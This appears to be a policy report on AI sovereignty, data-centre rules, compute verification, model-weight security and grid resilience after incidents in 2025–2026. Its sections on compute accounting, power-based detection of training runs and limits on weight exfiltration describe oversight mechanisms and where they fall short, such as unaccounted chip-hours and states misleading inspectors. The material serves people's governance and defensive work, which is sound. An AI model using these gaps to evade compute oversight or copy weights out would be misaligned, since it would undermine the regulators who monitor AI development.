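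In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) make a more general case for managed dependence. Both work at the consultancy Accenture but wrote in a personal capacity. They treat sovereignty as a matter of degree and divide it into data, compute, models and norms (local languages and values). In their mathematical model, part of a country's control over AI models is the product of its data and compute capacities, each scored from 0 to 1. A country that scores 0.8 for compute and 0.1 for data gets 0.08, while one that scores 0.45 for both gets 0.20, so a government that spends everything on data centres may gain little.

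The model also estimates how open a country should be to foreign services and partnerships. Openness, O, runs from 0 for complete isolation to 1 for full participation. Its benefits are g × ln(1 + kO), so they grow more slowly as openness increases, while the cost of exposure rises steadily at a rate p. The government gives sovereignty a weight of α and openness a weight of 1 − α, and its sensitivity to risk is λ. It should open up until the next bit of openness costs as much as it brings in, which gives:

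O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

With illustrative values of α = 0.5, g = 1, k = 4, p = 1 and λ = 0.8, the best level of openness is about 0.38. If an incident like the one in June made the government more worried about risk and raised λ to 1.2, the best level would fall to about 0.17. Nobody knows the true values for any country, so the formula shows the direction of the change better than its size.

The model leaves out an important connection between openness and domestic compute. In the model, the loss from exposure is the same however much compute a country has built at home. In practice, a government with enough domestic compute for its hospitals and tax office would lose less if a foreign supplier cut it off, so it could safely rent more of the rest from abroad.

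## What data-centre rules reveal about AI development

A government that can send inspectors into a data centre still has to know which one to choose and what to look for there. Oversight of the AI work in data centres takes five things, roughly in this order:

1. The authority knows that the site exists.
2. It knows who uses the computers there.
3. It knows what those users are training or running.
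4. It can judge whether the model is dangerous.
5. It can act, for example by cutting off a customer or closing the site.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between the uses of compute that a developer declares and those it does not. For declared uses, an inspector confirms that the developer produced the model as claimed and that the model passes the required tests. For undeclared uses, the inspector has to account for all the computing at known data centres and then make sure that there are no unknown ones. Checking for undeclared uses is harder because the inspector has to prove that something did not happen.

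Most data-centre rules help an authority to find sites but tell it little about the AI work inside them:

| | Site | User | Work | Danger | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity targets | Totals only | No | No | No | None |
| Permits and grid connections | Yes, before construction | The developer of the site | No | No | Refuse, or attach conditions |
| EU energy database | Yes, from 500 kW of IT power | Owner and operator | No | No | None over AI |
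| PUE limits | Yes, if officials check | Owner or operator | No | No | Stop a wasteful site |
| EU assurance levels for cloud services | Sites that serve public bodies | The provider, its owners and staff | No | No | Exclude from public contracts |
| EU AI Act | No | The model's developer | Compute, time and energy of training | Evaluations of the largest models | Fines; restrict the model in the EU |

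The AI Act covers the steps that the other rules miss, but it starts from the model instead of the building.

### Two sets of records in the EU

Data-centre operators enter each site's municipality, opening date, IT power and energy use in an EU database, along with the names and contact details of its owner and operator. An official could use this as a list of buildings to visit. The reporting threshold of 500 kW is enough to power about 385 H100 chips, so any cluster large enough to train a major model is well above it. However, many sites that should report have not done so.

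The database is much less useful for identifying data centres' customers. Operators do not have to name them, and the European Commission lets colocation operators collect figures from their tenants through an anonymous system. That is reasonable for energy statistics, but an AI regulator would want the customers' names most. The figures also arrive late, because operators report by 15 May on the previous calendar year. A training run that ended in March 2026 would enter the database in spring 2027, included in an annual total but not listed separately.

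A clause in EU law requires officials to keep the figures for individual sites confidential. Schmidt and Joyner (2026) reported in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had secured the clause. The Commission denied copying the industry's wording, according to AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026). A month later, 35 members of the European Parliament asked it to scrap the clause, which they called unlawful (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

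The secrecy is a greater obstacle for journalists and researchers than for regulators, who can already see the figures for sites in their own country. The planned public label would help outsiders a little. The European Commission's March 2026 draft of the label names the site and its operator and gives a size category. But the top category covers everything above 10 MW, so a 12 MW site and a 1 GW campus would be in the same category.

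The AI Act's documentation rules cover general-purpose models, except some open-source ones. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, developers must record the computation they used for training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy use. They must give these records to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, if it requests them. Signatories to the EU's code of practice, the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), also commit to keeping their documentation up to date.

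If developers do not know how much energy a model used, they can estimate it from the computation. An energy figure estimated this way cannot be used to check the reported computation, because any error in the computation carries over into the estimate. For example, if a developer used 10²⁶ operations but reported 10²⁵ by mistake and calculated the energy from that, both figures would be ten times too low but still consistent with each other.

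| | EU data-centre database | AI Act documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A site | A model |
| Who provides the data | The operator | The developer |
| Coverage | Sites in the EU | Models on the EU market, wherever developers train them |
| Energy | The whole site over a calendar year | One model |
| Computing | Benchmark scores for new servers | Operations used in training |
| Who can see it | The Commission and the host country | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |

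No EU law links these two sets of records. The simplest way to link them would be to require developers to list the data centres where they trained each model, with dates. If a developer then declared 90 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of training at a site whose operator had reported only 60 GWh of IT energy for the year, one of the figures would have to be wrong. The Commission could make this comparison itself because it has access to both. But the comparison would catch only large discrepancies, and it would not work for models trained outside the EU, for example in Texas, because the database does not cover data centres there.

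A study for the Commission could lead to such a link. It is developing a way to measure AI's energy use under the AI Act and may support a future label for AI energy and emissions, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight* (Spencer Jones, 2026) lists the data the study treats as relevant, including hardware type, the location of the computation and the data centre's overheads. The study is meant to save energy, but a record of which chips trained a model, and where, would be just as useful for AI safety.

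Other governments have less information. A legal comparison in NEPIC's *Artificial intelligence* finds no British equivalent of the EU database. Large companies in the UK report one energy total for the whole business, so a cloud provider with ten sites does not have to say how much each one uses. In the United States, a 2024 Senate bill on AI's environmental effects would have created only a voluntary scheme.

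### The energy needed for a large training run

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, ten times the amount at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and at 40% utilisation it achieves 4 × 10¹⁴. The run therefore needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

At 1.3 kW per chip, including its share of the server, that comes to 90 GWh. To finish in 90 days, or 2,160 hours, the developer would need about 32,000 chips drawing 42 MW. Blackwell chips do the same work with much less energy:

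| 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, 40% utilisation | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 69 million | 28 million |
| Chips | 32,000 | 13,000 |
| IT energy | 90 GWh | 50 GWh |
| IT power | 42 MW | 23 MW |
| Facility power at a PUE of 1.25 | 52 MW | 29 MW |

If computation per watt keeps improving by a third each year, chips two years newer than Blackwell would need 28 GWh and 13 MW for the same training run. Shorter number formats could reduce both figures further. A law requiring developers to report training runs above 30 MW would cover this run on H100s but not on Blackwell chips.

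### Why an annual total cannot reveal a training run

Consider a site with 100 MW of IT capacity that draws 60 MW on average. It uses 526 GWh of IT energy a year, which could come from either of these patterns:

- Customers run chatbots, websites and databases at a steady 60 MW all year.
- A developer trains the 10²⁶ model on Blackwell chips for 90 days at 23 MW while other customers use 37 MW. For the rest of the year, customers use 60 MW for ordinary services.

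The operator would report the same total in both cases, and probably the same PUE. The training run accounts for less than 10% of the site's energy. At a 1 GW campus with 800 MW of IT capacity and 60% average use, it would account for about 1%.

Comparing one year with the next would not help much either, because new sites take years to fill, and a single new customer drawing a constant 5.7 MW would add the same 50 GWh as the training run.

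Hourly readings from each hall or rack would be more useful, because training draws steadier power than chatbots do. But a weather model or a large batch of scientific calculations can also run steadily for weeks. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that classifying work from power use alone would be difficult if a well-resourced state were trying to mislead inspectors. They think it might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then learn the power pattern of each kind of work.

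A national regulator has an easier task than inspectors in a rival country because it deals mainly with companies that keep invoices, employ people who could report a violation, and can be fined for false records. For such a regulator, detailed power readings could be a good way to check what a company has said, even though the readings alone are a poor way to find out the same information.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

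Baker and colleagues describe a stronger method, called compute accounting. The operator declares all the large jobs its chips have run. Inspectors rerun samples of these jobs on a separate cluster that both sides trust, to check the declarations. They also use power meters and other sensors to estimate the site's total computing. If the declared jobs add up to that total, the chips had no time left for undeclared work.

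The records would have to be nearly complete. A cluster of 13,000 Blackwell chips provides 28 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the operator could account for 90% of them, the remaining 2.8 million would still allow about 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilisation, enough to train a model at the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk.

Baker and colleagues propose five other methods so that a country would not have to rely on sensors alone: security features built into chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest. The technical methods still need substantial research, and some would require new equipment.

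Even perfect accounting would not show whether a model was dangerous. Someone would still have to test it and check that the company had handed over the model it planned to release. Some chips can already help confirm that the model is the same one, by running a program in a protected area that neither the developer nor the tester can secretly alter. But Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation is still at an early stage, so a model could pass every test and still have dangerous abilities that nobody had thought to test for.

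### Finding data centres from the outside

A government usually learns about data centres on its own territory from permits and grid applications. To find those in other countries, it has to rely on outside evidence. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews this evidence and concludes that most AI data centres with at least 10 MW, or around 10,000 H100s, can be found if nobody is trying to conceal them. The main method is satellite imagery, which can show the distinctive cooling equipment at large sites. Smaller sites look much more like other commercial buildings, so detection quickly becomes less reliable.

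The 10 MW figure comes from a single open-source analysis. Its software recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four sites are very few to base a limit on, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller data centres. But even a 10 MW site matters for safety, since 10,000 H100s could train a model to the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold in about a month.

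Electricity records have a similar weakness, because the size of a site's load does not show that it is running AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills can also draw 10 MW around the clock.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has compiled a public census of the largest AI data centres from permits, company documents and satellite images. The sites it has identified hold 15% of an estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for the largest facilities, so outside researchers could find more with a wider search. It has traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Researchers therefore know who owns most of the world's AI chips but not which buildings most of them are in.

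Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips more than buildings. A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, so an authority could follow each one from the factory to its installation. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run across several data centres, which makes the size of any single building less important. Satellite images would then mainly be used to check the chip records.

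### Cloud providers as a source of information

When a developer rents compute, the cloud provider is best placed to know who is using the chips and how heavily. Two of the eight international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require compute providers to verify their customers' identities, much as banks do.

A provider could notice a large training run from its billing records, without reading the customer's code. A customer who rented 13,000 Blackwell chips for 90 days would be billed for 28 million chip-hours. In that time, the chips could perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations at full speed, or 10²⁶ at 40% utilisation. A law could require the provider to notify the authorities of any rental large enough to pass a threshold. The customer might be running a popular chatbot instead, so a notification would be a reason to ask questions but would not prove that the customer was training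 a model.

Provider reporting would work less well for companies such as Google that train models in their own data centres, because the provider and the customer would be the same company. A regulator would need its own auditors there. Colocation operators would also know less about their customers than cloud providers do. A developer might use several providers, so somebody would have to add up the reports. Foreign providers' home governments might also object to their sharing customers' details.

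Customers also have a legitimate interest in privacy, because a rival could learn a lot from the size and date of a company's training runs. A high threshold would limit the harm, since hospitals, universities and start-ups rarely rent thousands of chips for months.

### How far full oversight could go

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) show how much more a strict international regime would require. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction if built with anything like current methods. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban groups of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent computing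 power in other chips, outside monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous access.

Sixteen H100s draw about 21 kW, and the EU's reporting threshold of 500 kW is about 24 times that. The number 16 fits the draft's limits on training fairly well, because at 40% utilisation 16 H100s would take 18 days to perform 10²² operations but nearly five years to perform 10²⁴.

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up useful AI, impose costs on industry and risk leaking sensitive information, and that governments do not yet have the political will for it. A regulator that wanted only to evaluate the most capable models would need to intrude far less, but it would still have to know which sites had many accelerators and who was using them, and current data-centre reporting does not provide either.

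### Protecting model weights

Data-centre policy can also make AI safer without monitoring customers. A thief who copied a model's weights could remove its safeguards and run it anywhere. The weights are stored on servers, so protecting them depends in large part on the data centre's security.

In January 2026 the UK announced a joint research programme between DSIT, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) lists threats including the theft of weights, tampering with a model's behaviour, and AI agents that compromise the systems they run on. The government asked companies and researchers to suggest protections by the end of February, and planned to use the answers to shape technical pilots.

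Data centres could help protect model weights from theft by limiting how fast data can leave the servers. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about one terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy them in 13 minutes. At a limit of one megabyte per second, the copy would take nearly 12 days, which gives security staff time to notice. The limited connection could still carry roughly 250,000 tokens of text per second to users, although images and video would need more bandwidth.

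Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar limit for a different purpose. A group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a slow link to the outside could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a much larger training run. An inspector could check the cables without seeing any code.

The UK programme may also study attestation, which means producing reliable evidence that a system is running the approved hardware, software and weights. A developer would want this evidence to detect tampering, and a regulator could use it to confirm that the model in a data centre was the one it had tested. Baker and colleagues' first verification method relies on some of the same chip features.

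The programme is still research and imposes no requirements on data centres. Strong security can slow down computing and be expensive to add to existing sites, and the UK government asked about both problems in its request for information. Building security into new sites could be cheaper, so the government would gain most by settling its requirements before developers build the AI Growth Zones.

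### Public compute for safety research

A safety body that rents compute may depend on a company whose models it tests. DSIT therefore argues that the AI Security Institute needs reliable compute in trusted environments so that it can work independently. The UK's roadmap guarantees the institute public compute for evaluations, attempts to get past models' safeguards and analysis of risks from the most advanced AI. The institute decides how to use its allocation, but the guarantee does not set an amount.

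The UK's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,444 H100s, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025). At 40% utilisation, the whole machine would take about 53 days to train a model using 10²⁵ operations and nearly a year and a half to train one using 10²⁶, so it is too small to compete with the leading developers.

Testing a model takes much less computation than training one. Generating a token takes roughly two operations for each of a model's active parameters, so generating a million answers of 10,000 tokens each from a model with a trillion active parameters would take about 2 × 10²² operations. Isambard-AI could do this in around 10 hours at 10% utilisation. Research that retrains models to study how dangerous behaviour develops would need more computation, but a modest share of one public machine can support a lot of safety work.

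The institute has to share Isambard-AI with other government priorities. According to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*, start-ups backed by the government's Sovereign AI Unit can each receive up to a million GPU-hours. That is about 2% of the machine's annual capacity, so ten awards of that size would use about a fifth. A fixed minimum of GPU-hours for the institute would protect safety research if demand from companies grew.

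Compute also does not give the institute access to the models. The institute can run models with published weights on its own machines, but it needs the developer's cooperation, or a legal right, to test the rest.

### Does building more compute feed a race?

Some people object that public support for data centres makes AI more dangerous. The argument runs as follows:

1. Governments subsidise compute partly because other governments do.
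2. More compute lets developers train more capable models sooner.
3. Governments that fear falling behind become less willing to impose safety rules.
4. Developers therefore build dangerous systems before anyone knows how to control them.

Some evidence supports the first and third steps. DSIT's roadmap describes "a global race" and cites multibillion-dollar investments by the United States, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as a reason for the UK to act. Baker and colleagues report that both American and Chinese lawmakers seem to have retreated from more ambitious AI rules to avoid falling behind each other.

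Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem. Suppose two countries each get 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points instead of 3. Verification could help, because each could agree to hold back as long as it could see the other doing the same.

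The second step is weaker for a country like the UK. While accelerators are scarce, a British subsidy mainly changes where the computing happens. Over several years, however, extra demand could encourage chipmakers to build more factories, and the effect could be larger if many countries offered subsidies.

Building data centres in many countries could also make an international agreement harder to reach. Scher and Thiergart point out that verification is easier when AI compute is concentrated, because fewer governments have to take part. If 30 countries each had a cluster that could train an advanced model, all 30 would need to admit inspectors. But concentrating compute in two countries would leave other countries dependent on those two to regulate it well.

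Supporters of domestic compute reply that a state without any has no influence over AI. DSIT expects countries with world-class infrastructure to "shape the future of AI, not just consume it". The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues partly supports this, since its governing council would begin with only the United States and China, where most advanced AI development takes place. But it also suggests that such influence takes far more compute than the UK plans to build, because a country with less than 3% of the world's data-centre capacity would not be a founding member.

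Countries can also gain influence through means other than compute. The Netherlands has influence through ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. The EU can set conditions for access to its market, and the UK has a respected testing institute. The claim "no compute, no influence" is therefore too strong, although some compute helps, especially for testing models independently.

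The race objection should count more against some projects than others. Isambard-AI could not train a leading model in a reasonable time, so giving the AI Security Institute part of it adds almost nothing to a race, whereas a subsidised 1 GW campus could train several such models at once. If a government wants to support such a campus anyway, it could offer the cheaper electricity only to operators that keep records of chip-hours, identify their largest customers and admit inspectors. The public would then get some oversight in return for the extra compute, and other governments could check what it was for.

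## Whether domestic data centres make a country more resilient

Governments also argue that data centres at home will keep essential services running in a crisis. Resilience can mean three things here:

- A resilient site keeps computing when its equipment fails or the mains power cuts out.
- Resilient access to AI services means that hospitals, banks and officials can still use those services after a data centre, a supplier or a foreign connection fails.
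- A resilient electricity grid keeps its voltage and frequency steady when a power line, a power station or a large customer suddenly disconnects.

A measure that improves one of these can harm another:

| Measure | Site | Access to AI services | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup power that takes over at the slightest disturbance | Helps | Helps | Harms, if many sites switch at once |
| A second domestic site with live copies | Little effect | Helps, unless one event hits both sites | Adds demand |
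| Cutting off data centres in a power shortage | Harms | Harms, unless the work can wait or move | Helps |
| Several large sites in one zone | Can help, through shared security | Harms, if the whole zone fails | Makes a large sudden loss more likely |
| Live copies in an allied country | Little effect | Helps in a local disaster | Moves demand abroad |

### A fire, a software fault and a heatwave

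On 26 September 2025, a lithium battery exploded at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon while workers were replacing equipment in the uninterruptible power supply. The fire burned for nearly 22 hours, and 647 government systems went down, including the main public-services portal and the national system for reporting infectious diseases.

The fire destroyed 96 of these systems. The government first expected to restore them within two weeks, then said it could take a month (Lee, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*, 2025). On the thirteenth day, only 167 systems were running again (The Asia Business Daily, *Government Network Restoration Rate at 25.8%... 167 Systems Recovered*, 2025). After four weeks, 450 of a revised total of 709 were running (w.media, *South Korea DC fire*, 2025).

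The South Korean government already owned and ran the NIRS data centre in Daejeon when it caught fire, so more national control would not have helped. The government lacked duplicate systems. Only 28 of the 647 systems had a backup server that would take over immediately, and none of the 96 destroyed systems did, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). Officials planned to rebuild the lost systems at another government data centre in Daegu (The Asia Business Daily's *Fifth-Floor Data Center at NIRS Destroyed by Fire, All Core Systems Halted*), so they apparently already had a suitable second site but had not copied the systems to it.

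A software fault, rather than damage to a building, caused a large cloud outage the following month. On 20 October 2025, automated programs at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in Virginia interfered with each other and deleted the internet address of an important database service. Other software could no longer find the database, and the failure spread. AWS took about 15 hours to recover fully. People around the world lost access to apps such as Snapchat, and in the UK the outage affected several banks and the tax authority.

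AWS has several separate groups of data centres in Virginia, but they all relied on the faulty software. Some AWS services in other countries also depended on functions that ran only in Virginia. A British customer could therefore have servers in London and still lose part of its service. To avoid this, it needed a copy of the service that could run without Virginia, regardless of who owned the data centre.

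A second data centre can fail along with the first if both are exposed to the same weather. In July 2022, two separate data centres serving one NHS trust broke down during a heatwave. Most clinical IT systems at three hospitals went down, and the trust incurred £1.4 million in unplanned technology costs, according to the UK government's factsheet on data-centre regulation (2026).

Shared risks can greatly increase the chance that two data centres fail together. Suppose each of two sites has a 2% chance of a long failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both sites fail in the same year is 0.04%. If there is also a 0.5% chance of a single event that disables both, such as a heatwave or a regional blackout, the total rises to about 0.54%, more than 13 times as high. Adding a third site in the same area would hardly reduce this risk.

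### Drone strikes on Gulf data centres

The location of data centres mattered most in the Iran war of 2026. Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain (AFP's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026)). The Uptime Institute said the strikes on 1 March were the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies (cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's infrastructure.

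*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that customers lost access to banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software. According to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026), AWS still listed services in Bahrain as "disrupted" on 24 March, and Reuters had reported a second disruption that month.

AWS had duplicated its data centres within the UAE. It divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres far enough apart that a fire or flood should affect only one. The drones took two of the UAE's three zones offline. A customer with a live copy in Europe could have switched to it, but a customer with copies only in the UAE might have lost everything.

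A locally owned data centre would have been as easy to damage as Amazon's, although Iran might have had less reason to attack it. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that analysts link the strikes to AI's growing strategic role, and the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude. A Gulf bank may therefore have lost its payment system partly because the US military used the same cloud provider.

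### How data centres can disturb the grid

On 22 July 2026, data centres drawing nearly 3.9 GW suddenly switched from the US grid to their own generators. PJM (2026), which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, reports that this followed a routine disturbance and was the largest such transfer in its history, equivalent to nearly 40% of the roughly 10 GW used by large computing sites on its grid.

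An event like this can unfold in a few seconds:

1. A fault, such as a lightning strike on a power line, briefly lowers the voltage.
2. Control systems at many data centres detect the dip and switch the servers to batteries, then to generators.
3. The grid loses gigawatts of demand. Power stations are now producing more than customers use, so frequency and voltage rise.
4. If they rise too far, power stations and other equipment disconnect to protect themselves, which can cause a blackout.

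The data centres can cause the opposite problem if they all reconnect at once. According to EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*, cooling equipment, backup controls and uninterruptible power supplies can cut or restore demand faster than grid planners' models assume.

In July, the data centres together put everyone else's electricity at risk by protecting themselves as their owners intended. PJM kept the grid stable, and the data centres' customers may not have noticed anything.

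AI training can also disturb the grid while the data centre stays connected. The chips pause together to exchange results, so the cluster's power demand drops at each pause and then rises again. If demand drops from 100 MW to 40 MW, the grid has to absorb a 60 MW swing, possibly every few seconds. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, considers these fluctuations a "high impact" risk, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*.

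### NERC's alert of May 2026

On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, about computing sites. It had issued only two others in 58 years, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). Data centres had already dropped off the grid unexpectedly several times, and NERC (2026) acknowledged that planning studies had not predicted these losses.

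The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), asks grid companies to take seven actions:

1. Collect detailed information about each data centre, including its UPS settings, its backup generators, how quickly its demand can change and what it will be used for.
2. Study how much computing load each area can take, and what would happen if many sites disconnected together.
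3. Review the risks again when a data centre grows, changes its electrical settings or switches to a very different use.
4. Test new data centres before they enter service, if possible at full load and with no load.
5. Plan the network so that ordinary faults do not cut data centres off, and help owners to improve "ride-through", the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance.
6. Install devices that record how data centres behave during faults.
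7. Set up direct communication with data centres, so that grid operators can give them instructions before an emergency.

Grid companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but they did not have to carry out the alert's actions and would face no penalty for ignoring them. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) nonetheless says companies "must implement" the actions, which overstates the alert's legal force.

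The alert could also help AI oversight, although NERC had a different purpose. Grid planners would ask each data centre how much of its capacity was for AI training, for running finished models or for cryptocurrency mining. A change from data storage to AI training would lead to a new review. The EU's energy database collects no comparable information. However, the alert does not require American grid companies to share the information with AI regulators, and a data centre could describe its plans inaccurately.

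Binding reliability rules for data centres are now close. In June, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told regional grid operators to fix their rules on data centres (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). In July, it ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write mandatory standards (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). A proposal passed its final industry ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC and the grid operator PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

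The NERC standards, as they stood in October, would cover computing sites of 50 MW or more. In the spring, NERC had planned to register sites from 20 MW. The higher threshold exempts smaller operators, but a hundred 40 MW sites, none of them covered, could disconnect together and remove 4 GW of demand, slightly more than in the July event.

PJM's proposal would require sites of 50 MW or more to stay connected during specified disturbances. If FERC approves it, the rule will take effect on 16 January 2027, and existing sites will have a year to comply. PJM believes the rule would have reduced the effects of the July event.

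Texas already has a ride-through standard, and Cooper (2026) argues in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that the first sites built to it prove that firm rules need not slow development. Cooper runs ON.energy, which sells power equipment to data centres. The sites had not started operating when he wrote, so they may show that developers can afford to comply, but nobody can tell how well the rule works until a real fault occurs.

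### Flexible demand and emergency disconnection

To keep the grid stable, data centres need to stay connected during brief faults and use less power during shortages that last hours. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires new sites of 75 MW or more to have equipment that lets grid companies disconnect them in an emergency that requires power cuts. The state's grid operator can also tell sites to reduce demand or use their backup generators. Australia's planned standards include a similar duty to reduce demand.

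Flexibility could also let more data centres connect, because grids have spare capacity for most of the year. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that existing US power systems could supply 76 GW of new demand if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their maximum annual electricity use, or 126 GW if they gave up 1%. For a 100 MW site, 0.25% is 2,190 MWh, or about 22 hours at full power. A developer facing a five-year wait for a grid connection might accept that reduction to connect sooner.

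These estimates cover electricity supply but not whether local power lines can carry it, so the amount that could connect is probably smaller. Data centres that switch to diesel generators would also add to local air pollution.

How much a shortage harms customers depends on which work stops. Cruzes rates large batches of data analysis as the easiest computing to move to another time or place. A developer can also save a training run's progress and pause it for a few hours, but a hospital using AI to read scans cannot wait that long. Operators therefore need to know before an emergency which racks support urgent services, and the exercises in the UK's Data Centre Covenant could help them find out.

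The Texas equipment would be a poor way to shut down dangerous AI. It disconnects a data centre from the grid, but a site with enough generators could keep computing. The law also deals with electricity emergencies and gives officials no new power over AI models.

### Legal protection for data centres

The UK made data centres part of its critical national infrastructure in September 2024. Bryant (2024), then the minister for data protection and telecoms, announced the change to Parliament in *Data and Digital Infrastructure*, alongside other measures on security and resilience. The status puts data centres on an equal footing with water and energy, but it did not create minimum requirements for cyber security or for keeping services running.

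The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would regulate data centres with at least 1 MW of IT capacity, or 10 MW if a company runs the site only for its own use. According to the government's factsheet, operators would have to manage security risks, limit the effects of incidents and register with Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom could inspect sites, interview staff and impose fines.

Operators would have to notify Ofcom within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. They would also have to tell the customers the incident had probably harmed, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The duty to report would also cover incidents that could have had a significant impact but did not, so Ofcom could learn about a dangerous battery fault before it caused a fire like the one in South Korea.

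The bill is close to becoming law. The House of Commons considered the House of Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December. The duties on data centres will start only after ministers make further regulations.

A size threshold can miss a small data centre that many people depend on, such as an 800 kW site that holds the only copy of a hospital's records. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment that would address this gap by letting Ofcom include any site whose failure would probably have a significant impact on the economy or daily life, whatever its IT load (UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026)).

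In October, the government proposed a different amendment to help it understand how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ofcom's register could also give an AI regulator a list of sites, which the UK now lacks. But the bill mainly protects sites, and would not keep an AI service available if a foreign government ordered the developer to withdraw its model, as happened in June.

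Singapore has gone further by requiring licences. According to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026), its parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026, and about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence. The regulator can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore. The law covers energy efficiency as well as security and resilience, so one regulator can decide how to balance them when they conflict.

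### The energy cost of backup

Backup sites use extra energy. Suppose an operator has two sites, each large enough to run 10 MW of servers, and normally divides a 10 MW load equally between them. As in the earlier example of a half-empty building, each site has a fixed overhead of 1 MW plus 0.2 MW for each megawatt of IT power.

| | IT power | Overhead | Total | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site doing all the work | 10 MW | 3 MW | 13 MW | 1.30 |
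| Two sites sharing the work | 10 MW | 4 MW | 14 MW | 1.40 |

The extra megawatt uses 8,760 MWh a year, which costs €876,000 at €100 per MWh. This excludes the electricity that idle spare servers use. The two sites would also exceed the Covenant's PUE limit of 1.3, although they would be much more resilient than the single site that meets it.

For AI, the spare chips cost far more than the electricity. A full set of spares for 10 MW of Blackwell chips would be about 5,600 chips, costing about €167 million at an illustrative €30,000 each. An operator could recover much of this cost by using the spare chips for work that can stop at short notice, such as analysing old data. Customers using them would have to accept that they could lose access in an emergency.

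Most services do not need a full live copy of their systems. A tax office could keep daily copies of its records in another city and accept a few days' interruption, while an ambulance service would need a second system that takes over immediately. Regulators could allow a higher PUE at sites that keep spare capacity for essential services, as long as operators regularly test the backup.

### Zones put many sites in one place

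Governments increase shared risks when they encourage companies to build data centres close together. Several sites in one acceleration zone may depend on the same substation. Singapore's four newest projects will all be on Jurong Island. If the UK divided its 6 GW of AI capacity equally among its five AI Growth Zones, losing one zone would remove a fifth of the total.

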